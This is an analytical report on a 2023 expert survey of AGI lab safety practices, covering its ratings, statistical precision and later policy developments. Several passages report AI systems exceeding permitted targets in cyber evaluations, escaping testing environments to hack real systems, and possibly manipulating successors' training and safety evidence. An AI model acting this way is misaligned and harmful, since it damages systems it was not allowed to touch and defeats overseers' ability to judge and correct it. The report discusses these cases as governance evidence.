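| Monitoring systems and their uses | 40 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 of 51 agreed |
| Internal review before publication | 38 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 of 51 agreed |
| Significant share of staff on safety | 37 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Nobody disagreed |
| Industry sharing of security information | 20 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Nobody disagreed |
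| Publishing an alignment strategy | 19 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Nobody disagreed |
| Know-your-customer screening | 17 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Nobody disagreed |

A lack of disagreement is weaker evidence of consensus than broad agreement. Nobody opposed know-your-customer screening, but five of the 38 people who answered did not support it either, and it ranks only 30th by mean rating. The questions about screening, security sharing and publishing an alignment strategy were also optional, so about a dozen people who might have objected did not answer.

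### What the five top-rated practices involve

The highest-rated statement, with a mean of 1.90, was that labs should take extensive measures to identify, analyze and evaluate the risks of powerful models before deploying them. Identifying a risk means working out what could go wrong, for example that criminals might use a model to write malware. Analyzing it means estimating how likely that is and how much harm it would do. Evaluating it means deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The statement doesn't require labs to act on the results, so a lab could follow it and still release a model that it had found to pose a serious risk.

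Dangerous capability evaluations (1.88) test whether a model has abilities that could cause serious harm. The survey's examples were misuse potential, the ability to manipulate people and power-seeking behavior. ARC's tests of GPT-4 also covered situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its situation. These tests measure only the model, but a risk assessment also has to consider who will have access to it and what safeguards are in place. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it was still unclear what a lab should do after finding a dangerous capability. Slightly fewer people strongly agreed with pausing development if the evaluations found something dangerous enough (38) than with running the evaluations (44).

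In a third-party model audit (1.80), an outside organization would examine a powerful model before its release. The lab would commission the audit, so it would presumably choose and pay the auditor, giving the auditor a reason to keep the lab happy. The statement did not specify what the auditor should check, how much access it would need, or whether a bad result should stop the release, so two people could have strongly agreed with it while imagining very different audits.

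Safety restrictions (1.80) apply after a model is released and could limit who can use it, what they can use it for, and whether it can access the internet. The statement called for "appropriate" restrictions, which would be hard to oppose. Support was much lower for one specific restriction, offering powerful models only through an API (1.19), even though that statement said only that labs should "strongly consider" it.

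In this survey, red teaming (1.76) meant hiring external teams to attack a powerful model before release. An audit would ideally compare a model with a fixed set of criteria, while a red team looks for any kind of failure. If the team finds a failure, the lab knows the model has that problem, but if it finds none, the model may be safe or the team may have lacked time or skill.

Four of these five practices involve examining a model before its release, and they overlap enough that the near-unanimous support for them is closer to one finding than to four. For example, an auditor might run the capability evaluations or hire the red team, and the lab would use all the results in its risk assessment.

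### The middle of the table

Averaging the mean ratings within each of the authors' eight areas gives a rough picture of where support was strongest.

| Area | Average | Highest-rated statement | Lowest-rated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-deployment | 1.71 | Monitoring systems and their uses (1.75) | Emergency response plan (1.65) |
| Information security | 1.53 | Security incident response plan (1.74) | Security on a par with intelligence agencies (1.40) |
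| Development | 1.47 | Dangerous capability evaluations (1.88) | Registering large training runs (1.06) |
| Risk management | 1.44 | Pre-deployment risk assessment (1.90) | Enterprise risk management (1.00) |
| External scrutiny | 1.42 | Third-party model audits (1.80) | Scrutiny by other labs (0.72) |
| Other | 1.33 | Background checks (1.33) | Background checks (1.33) |
| Communication | 1.22 | Internal review before publication (1.69) | Notifying other labs (0.44) |
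| Deployment | 1.21 | Safety restrictions (1.80) | Avoiding capability jumps (0.64) |

In most areas, the gap in agreement between the highest- and lowest-rated statements is much wider than the gap between areas. Respondents favored some practices in each area and were lukewarm about others, rather than favoring risk management or external scrutiny as a whole.

The exceptions are post-deployment and information security, where every statement had fairly high agreement. At least 96% of those who answered agreed with each of the four post-deployment statements. In information security, 37 of 38 people agreed that labs should take adequate measures against espionage, and 38 of 39 agreed that labs should have a plan for incidents such as cyberattacks.

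Of the 51 respondents, 45 supported even the statement about matching the security of intelligence agencies. Its mean score of 1.40 is almost the same as the 1.38 for appointing a chief risk officer. Keeping out a nation state would cost a lab far more than hiring one executive, so respondents were probably rating whether a practice would be good to have, without weighing its cost.

Respondents supported risk assessment more strongly than the corporate roles and bodies that oversee it. Forty-eight of 51 agreed that labs should assess risks before training a powerful model, not just before releasing it. Mean agreement was lower for having a board risk committee (1.39), a chief risk officer (1.38) and an internal audit team (1.29), though about half of those answering strongly agreed with each.

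Enterprise risk management came last in its area. The authors point out that a very similar statement, that labs should comply with information security standards, did much better, with a mean of 1.48. Both statements named two existing frameworks as examples and said that the framework should be tailored to AGI. The means leave out "I don't know" answers, so unfamiliarity with enterprise risk management can't directly explain the difference. Nine of the 38 people who rated enterprise risk management were neutral or opposed, compared with four of the 44 who rated security standards. The survey didn't ask for reasons, but perhaps people who work with software have seen security standards do some good and think of risk frameworks as paperwork.

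Schuett and colleagues conclude from these results that labs need to improve their risk management, especially its governance. An evaluator quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety* found it difficult to see how the results could support that. The evaluator has a point, because the ratings show what respondents wanted but not what labs were doing. Their conclusion also depends on a separate search of public information, in which Schuett and colleagues found none of the usual risk management structures at the leading labs. Together, the ratings and the search make a reasonable case that labs lacked something experts wanted, but they don't show that having it would make a lab safer.

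The communication statements about publishing more had solid support, with means from 1.37 to 1.50. Two of them, on publishing the results of risk assessments and of outside scrutiny, made an exception for proprietary or dangerous information, which made them easy for a company to accept. Avoiding hype had a mean of only 1.18, which the authors found surprising. Only one person disagreed with it, but 27 of the 44 who agreed did so only somewhat.

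### How precise the ranking is

The paper lists the fifty statements in order of mean rating, but the differences near the top are too small to support a strict ranking. The first ten means run from 1.90 down to 1.72, with standard errors between 0.05 and 0.10. A standard error estimates how much a mean would typically vary by chance between samples of the same size.

The gap between the first and tenth statements, pre-deployment risk assessment and incident reporting, is 0.18. Its standard error is about 0.10 (√(0.05² + 0.09²)), so the gap is less than twice its standard error, the usual minimum for ruling out chance. This calculation is rough because it treats the two sets of ratings as if different people had given them. Comparing each person's two ratings might give a more precise answer, but most gaps within the top ten are far smaller than 0.18.

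A single respondent could also change the order at the top of the list. One person strongly disagreed with red teaming. If that person had strongly agreed, red teaming would have ranked third instead of fifth. Its mean would have risen by 4/51, or about 0.08, which is as large as the gap between third place and tenth.

The order in the middle of the list is also uncertain. Publishing an alignment strategy ranks near the top of this middle group with a mean of 1.50, and internal audit teams rank about 17 places lower at 1.29. The standard errors of these means are 0.09 and 0.13, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

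Pre-deployment risk assessment, the highest-rated statement, scored 1.46 points higher than notifying other labs, the lowest-rated. That gap is about eight times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Thirteen people skipped the statement about notifying other labs, but even if all of them had strongly agreed, its mean would have risen only from 0.44 to 0.89, not enough to close the gap.

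The rating scale also limits what the ranking can show. When 47 of 51 people choose the highest answer, they cannot say that one practice matters more than another they also rated 2. Respondents never had to choose between practices, so the difference between 1.80 and 1.76 would not help a lab that could afford either an audit or a larger red team, but not both.

### How many statements pass a 75% test

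Schuett and colleagues write of a "broad consensus" but don't say how much agreement that requires. They acknowledge that their preregistered analysis plan did not include counting the statements with majority support. A bare majority is also a low bar for consensus, since nearly half the group may not support the statement.

Health researchers have a stricter convention. They often use Delphi studies, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and may change their answers after seeing the group's. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 100 Delphi studies and found that the most common definition of consensus was a percentage of agreement, with a median threshold of 75%. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 health studies and found the same median. But the thresholds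 ranged from 40% to 100%, and more studies used 70% or 80% than 75%, so 75% is a convention with no deeper justification.

By this test, 44 of the fifty statements pass, counting "I don't know" answers in the denominator as the paper does. Six fail.

| Statement | Agreed | Answered | Share | Share without "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 37 | 51 | 72.5% | 77.1% |
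| Scrutiny by other labs | 23 | 39 | 59.0% | 71.9% |
| Enterprise risk management | 29 | 51 | 56.9% | 76.3% |
| Avoid capability jumps | 21 | 37 | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Notify affected parties | 20 | 36 | 55.6% | 71.4% |
| Notify other labs | 16 | 38 | 42.1% | 50.0% |

The number of statements that pass depends on the threshold, with 45 passing at 70% agreement and 38 at 80%. The statements on tracking model weights and offering powerful models only through an API pass at 75%, but each would have failed with one fewer supporter. Excluding "I don't know" answers would make the statements on enterprise risk management and notifying a state actor pass at 75% too.

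How strongly people agreed makes a bigger difference. Some Delphi studies count only one point on the scale as agreement. If only "strongly agree" counted here, 11 of the 50 statements would reach 75%, and those are the safest answer to what nearly everyone in this group wanted. They are the five top-rated practices, plus monitoring, alignment techniques, security incident plans, testing after deployment, incident reporting and risk assessment before training.

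The comparison with Delphi studies is imperfect because the 2023 survey had one round and no feedback, which probably made 75% agreement harder to reach. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment in which participants were more likely to move toward the group's opinion after learning that agreement was above 75%. But they also note that panels of similar people reach consensus on more questions than mixed panels do, and the people on GovAI's list had a good deal in common, which may have made 75% easier to reach. Even a proper Delphi study would not have settled whether the practices work. The method ranks as the lowest level of evidence about cause and effect in a US health agency's recommendations, cited by Niederberger and Spranger (2020) in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*.

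Of the six statements that failed, four were about telling or involving people outside the lab before it releases a model.

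## Why did telling or involving outsiders before a release get the weakest support?

Respondents supported outside involvement when the lab chose the outsiders, as it would for audits and red teaming. Support was lower when the outsider was a rival, a government or someone the model might harm. Registering large training runs with a government also means telling an outsider about a model before its release, but it got more support than the other four practices below and passed the 75% test.

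| Statement | Strongly disagree | Somewhat disagree | Neither | Somewhat agree | Strongly agree | Don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify other labs | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Scrutiny by other labs | 1 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 0.72 |
| Notify affected parties | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Notify a state actor | 2 | 3 | 6 | 24 | 13 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Register large training runs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 21 | 19 | 2 | 1.06 |

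These five statements received 215 answers. Of those, 136 were "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree", 23 disagreed, 30 were neutral and 26 were "I don't know". About 11% of the answers disagreed, more than twice the rate for the whole survey. Even so, neutral and "I don't know" answers together outnumbered disagreement by more than two to one.

Notifying other labs came last mainly because only four of the 38 people who answered strongly agreed that labs should do it, the smallest share for any of the fifty statements. Five (13.2%) disagreed, while 28.9% were neutral and 15.8% didn't know. If those five had been neutral, the mean would have risen to 0.63, still the lowest. Disagreement mattered more for scrutiny by other labs. If the six respondents who disagreed with that statement had been neutral, its mean would have been 0.94, higher than the actual means for notifying governments or affected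 parties.

Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons, so every explanation of these ratings, including the few they offer, is a hypothesis. Participants in the 5 May workshop named obstacles that might apply, but they were discussing best practices in general, not these ratings.

Forty-nine of 51 respondents wanted labs to tell governments and each other about accidents and near misses, and 35 of 38 wanted them to share information about security threats and incidents. The statements with the weakest support involve the same recipients but concern upcoming releases, so respondents were not simply opposed to disclosure. Other labs can learn from an accident that has already happened, whereas an upcoming release is a commercial plan that the lab may want to keep quiet or change.

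### Notifying other labs

The full statement was "AGI labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models." Either an email the night before or a detailed account of the model's abilities three months ahead would satisfy this. The statement included no guidance on how the other labs should respond. Some of the 11 neutral respondents may have thought that notice alone would make no difference.

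Two obstacles from the workshop, antitrust law and the incentive to race, seem relevant. Antitrust law could apply because competitors would be telling each other their launch plans. A lab that learned of a rival's upcoming launch might also hurry its own and cut its testing short, although the paper does not record anyone making this argument about notification.

Schuett and colleagues thought respondents might have had substantive objections to notification or might just have doubted that it was feasible. They considered any doubts about feasibility exaggerated, since labs might already be notifying each other. As evidence, they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, which they thought was probably not a coincidence.

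This is weak evidence even if the timing was deliberate. A company can learn a rival's launch date from journalists or customers and may choose the same day to avoid losing attention. Such competition would give a lab a reason to keep its next launch date secret.

Labs have since found a way to share some safety information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the AI industry supports, signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

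- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards)
- threats, such as attempts to gain access to a model without permission
- "capabilities of concern", such as abilities that would help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack

The list doesn't include release plans. A lab might warn the others about a model's dangerous capability before launching it, but it could also wait until afterward. The agreement is therefore much closer to the popular statement on sharing security information than to the unpopular one on notification.

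The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other things, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. That account comes from the organization running the scheme, but it suggests that legal worries need not stop all cooperation, though they may still limit it. In May 2026 the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information.

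The Forum also doesn't include every lab. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese company was a member. Meserole had answered the 2023 survey while at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

### Letting rivals examine a model

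Of those who answered, 15.4% disagreed with the statement "AGI labs should allow researchers from other labs to scrutinize powerful models before deployment", and another 17.9% didn't know. Only one of the fifty statements, on avoiding jumps in capability, had a higher share of disagreement.

Concern about commercial secrets is the most obvious explanation, but probably not the main one. If it were, lab employees should have been the most reluctant, and they rated this statement higher than other respondents did. Workshop participants did list, as an open question, how to allow outside scrutiny of models without revealing sensitive information, a problem that is worst when the outsider works for a competitor.

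People outside the labs may have had a different worry, that rivals wouldn't judge each other's models honestly. A competitor has the skill and the motive to find faults in a model, but it also has reason to exaggerate them, or to go easy on a company that will soon test the competitor's own model. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility, and the ratings can't confirm it.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to this practice. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings that August. This showed that direct competitors could agree on access and criticize each other in public. But the models were already public, so the findings came too late to delay or change a launch. Testing before release would be a much bigger request, because each company would have to show a competitor an unannounced product.

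Third-party audits may have been much more popular because they avoid part of this difficulty. A neutral auditor would still need access to sensitive information, but it wouldn't be building a competing model.

### Warning the people a model would harm

Under this statement, a lab would warn "parties who will be negatively affected" by a powerful model before releasing it. Only two of the 36 people who answered disagreed, but eight (22.2%) said they didn't know. Only the statement on enterprise risk management had a higher share of "I don't know" answers, which the authors attributed to unfamiliar jargon. This statement contains no jargon, so people probably had difficulty with the idea itself.

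One likely difficulty is working out whom to notify. The authors don't suggest this, but a general-purpose model can affect people whom the lab can't identify in advance. A company planning a chemical plant can write to the people who live nearby, but if a language model makes fraud easier, almost anyone with a phone could be a victim. The model might also put translators out of work, but the lab has no list of translators to notify, and a few weeks' warning would do little to help them.

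The wording is also a problem because it refers to people who *will* be negatively affected. A lab that could identify them in advance would already know its product was going to hurt them, and some respondents may have thought it should fix the model or not release it. A lab's lawyers might also share the workshop participants' worry about lawsuits, since the notice would be written evidence that the company had expected the harm.

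Warning people in advance is more practical when whoever gives the warning knows who will be affected. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk AI system on them. The duty falls on the employer, which knows who its staff are, rather than on the company that made the underlying model.

Advance warning can also work in cybersecurity, because the organizations at risk are easier to identify and can protect themselves by fixing their software. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which provides for "trusted partners" to get early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also directs officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and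 local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate. Early access is more useful to a hospital than a warning that a dangerous model is coming. But the scheme is voluntary for AI companies and covers only one kind of harm.

### Telling a government before a release

Of the 51 respondents, 37 agreed with the statement "AGI labs should notify appropriate state actors before deploying powerful models", but 24 of them agreed only somewhat. Three respondents didn't know, far fewer than for notifying affected parties or other labs.

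Schuett and colleagues deliberately left the phrase "appropriate state actor" open. They speculate that uncertainty about which actor was meant lowered support for registering training runs, and it could have had the same effect here. This can't be the whole explanation, because the statement on reporting accidents was popular despite using almost the same phrase. However, that statement gave an incident database as an example, which may have helped respondents picture where a report would go.

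Some respondents may instead have feared that telling a government about a release would lead to needing its permission. A government that knows about a release in advance can ask the company to delay it. The survey has no evidence on this, but the concern had become a policy issue by 2026. Trump's order explicitly bars interpreting its section on frontier models as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

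Leading American labs have since agreed to go further than notification. OpenAI and Anthropic made research and testing agreements with the US government in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the standards agency NIST, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements provide for evaluations before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A lab has to tell the government that an unreleased model exists before the government can test it, so these agreements include notice in practice.

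The June order separately lets companies ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", a category based on hacking abilities. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. So the argument in 2026 was partly about how much time the government should get, which the 2023 statement had left open.

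In practice, a lab that wanted to notify the "appropriate" state actor in the US would also have several candidates. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA design the scheme, in consultation with several White House officials and the Commerce Department. The NSA's director decides which models it covers. CAISI, which has the testing agreements, belongs to Commerce, and BGR notes that the earlier draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations.

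It is also unclear how well the government can use what it learns. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalized the voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but still hadn't published it on 10 September. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some critics worry this could lead the center to change or play down its findings to suit the industry.

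The center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The UK's AI Security Institute was also testing models from OpenAI and another lab in the summer of 2026. OpenAI reports that on 3 August the institute alerted it that models in a routine cybersecurity evaluation had sometimes gone beyond the systems they had permission to attack. The institute identified 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model. The 2023 statement didn't mention this benefit of government involvement, that capable testers can tell a lab things about its own models.

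### Registering large training runs

The best supported of the five statements was that labs should tell "an appropriate state actor" about upcoming training runs "above a certain size". Forty of 51 respondents agreed, 19 of them strongly, while 13 strongly agreed with notifying a government before a release. The difference between the two means is small enough that it could be due to chance. If it is real, one reason might be that the statement about training runs is more concrete, since a company can measure the computing power a run uses, whereas "powerful models" is vague.

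The answers poorly fit the paper's explanation that support wasn't stronger because respondents were unsure which state actor was meant. Only two people said they didn't know and four were neutral, while five disagreed. Uncertainty about the recipient could have led some respondents to choose "somewhat agree", but so could uncertainty about anything else in the statement, such as what "a certain size" meant. Workshop participants asked how to set thresholds for computing power and adjust them over time.

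Governments soon set numerical thresholds. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report on planned and ongoing training of models that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. This requirement was close to the survey's proposal and came within six months of it. But it depended on who was president, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

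The EU's rule has a firmer basis because it is in legislation. Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. A company may therefore have to notify the Commission before a large run ends, although it doesn't have to register every run before it begins. The threshold is a tenth of Biden's, so while both rules were on the books, a training run could have exceeded the EU threshold but not the American one.

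## Why did limits on what companies may train or release divide respondents?

Respondents had firmer views about limits on what a lab may train or release than about notifying outsiders, where undecided respondents outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Of the 226 answers to the five statements below, 180 (80%) were in agreement, 25 were in disagreement, and 21 were neutral or "I don't know".

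| Statement | Strongly disagree | Somewhat disagree | Neither | Somewhat agree | Strongly agree | Don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid capability jumps | 2 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Treat internal deployments like external ones | 1 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Treat updates like new models | 0 | 7 | 2 | 18 | 23 | 1 | 1.14 |
| No unsafe open-sourcing | 1 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 29 | 0 | 1.25 |
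| Pause if a model is dangerous enough | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 38 | 0 | 1.61 |

The statements on capability jumps, open-sourcing and updates are among the five in the survey that the largest share of respondents disagreed with. Schuett and colleagues did not record respondents' reasons, but later events make some explanations more plausible than others.

### What the averages hide

Respondents were more divided over open-sourcing than over avoiding hype, although the two practices had similar mean scores (1.25 and 1.18). On open-sourcing, 29 people strongly agreed, seven disagreed and one was neutral. On avoiding hype, the most common answer was "somewhat agree", and only one person disagreed.

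Respondents disagreed more about open-sourcing than about avoiding hype. The variance of the ratings, which is their average squared distance from the mean, was 1.19 for open-sourcing and 0.51 for avoiding hype. Of the fifty statements, only avoiding capability jumps had a higher variance than open-sourcing, at 1.36.

Those two high variances come from different patterns. Most respondents firmly supported the limit on open-sourcing, a small group opposed it, and almost nobody was in between. Six of the seven opponents only somewhat disagreed, so "polarized" would be too strong a word. Answers on capability jumps were spread across the whole scale, and no more than 13 of the 37 people who responded gave the same answer.

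### Publishing a model's weights

Open-sourcing a model mainly means publishing its weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it. The lab can't see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. Someone can also train a copy further to remove its safeguards.

Open-sourcing a model undermines several of the survey's most popular practices. For example, 50 of 51 respondents wanted labs to monitor how people use their models, but a lab can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer. Eight respondents did not support the limit on open-sourcing, so at least seven wanted monitoring but did not support a limit that helps make it possible.

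Respondents who opposed the statement on open-sourcing may have disliked that it required labs to show that publishing a powerful model was safe enough before doing so. Nobody can test every modification that strangers might make, so a strict reader could take this as a ban. A ban would also give up the benefits of open weights, which let researchers study the model without the company's permission and make control of the technology less concentrated in a few companies.

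The statement was originally titled "No open-sourcing" but was renamed "no unsafe open-sourcing" in the paper to avoid misconceptions. If respondents saw the original title, it may have reduced support for the statement.

One respondent suggested a compromise in which labs use "responsible AI licenses" and other practices that allow for degrees of openness. These licenses let people use a model under certain conditions. They could deter a company that worries about lawsuits, but probably not a criminal.

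### Holding back a model that is too far ahead

The statement that labs "should not deploy models that are much more capable than any existing models" had the highest share of disagreement. Six of the 37 people who answered disagreed (16.2%). Its rank means little, because one fewer opponent would have lowered the share to 13.5%, just below the statements on open-sourcing and on updates (13.7% each). The weak support is more informative, since only 21 people agreed.

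The limit on releasing models much more capable than existing ones doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, unlike the limits on open-sourcing and on continuing development. Under this rule, a lab would have to hold back such a model even with strong evidence that it was safe, but it could release a dangerous model if a rival already had a similar one on the market. Anyone who thought releases should depend on test results had a good reason to disagree with the rule.

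Another possible objection is that the rule restrains only the leader. A lab in second place could release anything up to the leader's level, and would catch up while the leader waited. If the leader was the more careful company, the rule could make things worse. A supporter might answer that the leader could still advance in small steps, giving everyone else time to adapt to each one.

It is also unclear which models count as "existing". If a lab's unreleased models count, the lab could advance in small steps privately and release only the last model, which would be a large jump to the public. If only released models count, the lab could keep a far more capable model for its own staff.

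Respondents were more favorable to a similar limit on computing power. Forty-one of 51 (80.4%) agreed that labs should increase the computing power of their largest training runs only gradually. A lab knows how much computing power it plans to use before a run starts, but it can't be sure how capable the model will be until it has paid for the run. The limit also depends only on the lab's own past runs, not on what rivals have released.

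### Reassessing every significant update

Labs often change a model after releasing it, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). Under the statement on updates, a lab would treat a significantly changed model much like a new one and repeat the risk assessment. Of 51 respondents, 41 agreed and seven disagreed, none of them strongly.

The argument for reassessing a model after a significant update is that fine-tuning can give it new abilities or weaken its safeguards, which makes the original assessment out of date. Opponents probably accepted this, since 36 of the 37 people who rated a separate statement on testing models for dangerous capabilities after release agreed with it. They more likely objected to the cost of a full reassessment, which could also delay an update that fixes a safety problem. The word "significant" exempts minor changes, but the only example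 was additional fine-tuning, which can be large or small.

Anthropic later ran into this problem. Its first safety policy, from September 2023, required a new comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a model. The company doubled the interval to six months in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

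Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic publishes a broad risk report every three to six months, rather than with every new model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. This focuses effort where the risk is most likely to have changed, but the company decides what counts as significantly more capable.

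### Using a model inside the company

Internal deployment means that a company uses a model for its own work, whether or not it has released the model to others. Of 36 respondents, 28 agreed that labs should treat internal deployment much like an external release and assess the risks first, but 18 of those 28 agreed only somewhat.

Some respondents may have thought that a few hundred known employees using a model pose less risk than millions of strangers using it. There is also a practical difficulty, because a lab has to run a model to assess it. The statement didn't separate this kind of testing from everyday use, although its example, writing code, suggests that it referred to everyday use.

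The argument for caution is that a company's own staff may use a model with fewer restrictions than customers face, and that the model may have access to sensitive systems. Anthropic gives the example of a model that could manipulate both its successors' training and the evidence the company uses to judge their safety.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies were found in the summer of 2026 to have escaped internal testing environments. Some had hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. These models were being tested, not doing everyday work, but they show that a model can cause harm outside a company without involving any customers. That possibility may have sounded remote in 2023.

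Anthropic's policy now covers some internal use. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model its staff are using could pose significantly greater risks, from sabotage by the model or from automated research, than those it has already analyzed publicly. The 2023 statement called for an assessment before use, but this deadline can fall after staff have started using the model.

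In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund consider Anthropic's risk reports broadly consistent with the requirements for quarterly reports on catastrophic risk under California's SB 53 and for safety reports under the EU's Code of Practice. Freund was the survey's lead author, under an earlier name.

### The promise to pause

The full statement on pausing was "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected." It had by far the strongest support of the five, although lab employees were less enthusiastic than other respondents.

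The statement did not specify how dangerous a capability had to be, who would decide, or what would allow work to resume. Three respondents suggested practices that would fill some of these gaps. One wanted labs to set "red lines" in advance, and another wanted them to evaluate models during training and be ready to stop a run that looked risky. A third wanted labs to keep a way to switch to narrower systems in case they could not build AGI safely.

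The most obvious objection, raised at the survey team's workshop, is that a lab that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. This concern has persisted. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks. Competition between developers or states tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score, 3.49 out of 5.

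In September 2023, four months after the survey, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Its policy defined these levels and the protections each one required. Anthropic wrote in the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The promise was more specific than the survey's statement because it set out what would trigger a pause and what would end it.

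The promise also had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader and applied if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise altogether. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

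Williams and Freund describe a second justification, which is that a company has a reason not to find dangerous capabilities in its tests if finding one would force it to adopt expensive protections or stop work. The survey's proposals have the same problem, because nearly all respondents wanted labs both to test for dangerous capabilities and to pause if the results were bad enough. This gives a lab that runs its own tests a stake in the outcome. Outside testers would help if the lab could not choose lenient ones.

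Critics disputed how conditional the old promise had been. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the policy had clearly been presented as unconditional. Williams and Freund note the escape clause but agree that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

They first reacted negatively to the change, worrying that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They later saw it more favorably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep. This is a reasonable defense of dropping the promise, but it also suggests that a pledge like the one respondents supported was worth little without a way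 to enforce it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, is one of the survey's named respondents. The ratings are anonymous, so nobody outside the survey team can tell whether he supported pausing in 2023.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

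- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All competitors with such models have strong safety measures.** It will delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. For other situations, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Its promise to act when it is ahead resembles the survey's unpopular limit on capability jumps, because both restrain the leader. But the promise ends once Anthropic has enough evidence of safety or loses its lead. These conditions address two of the likely objections to the survey's limit.

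Nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model anyway, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026. It was meant to improve security and alignment, and no specific incident prompted it, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects including alignment.

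Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. It had limited employees' use of another model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, much as the 2023 statement had proposed for internal deployment.

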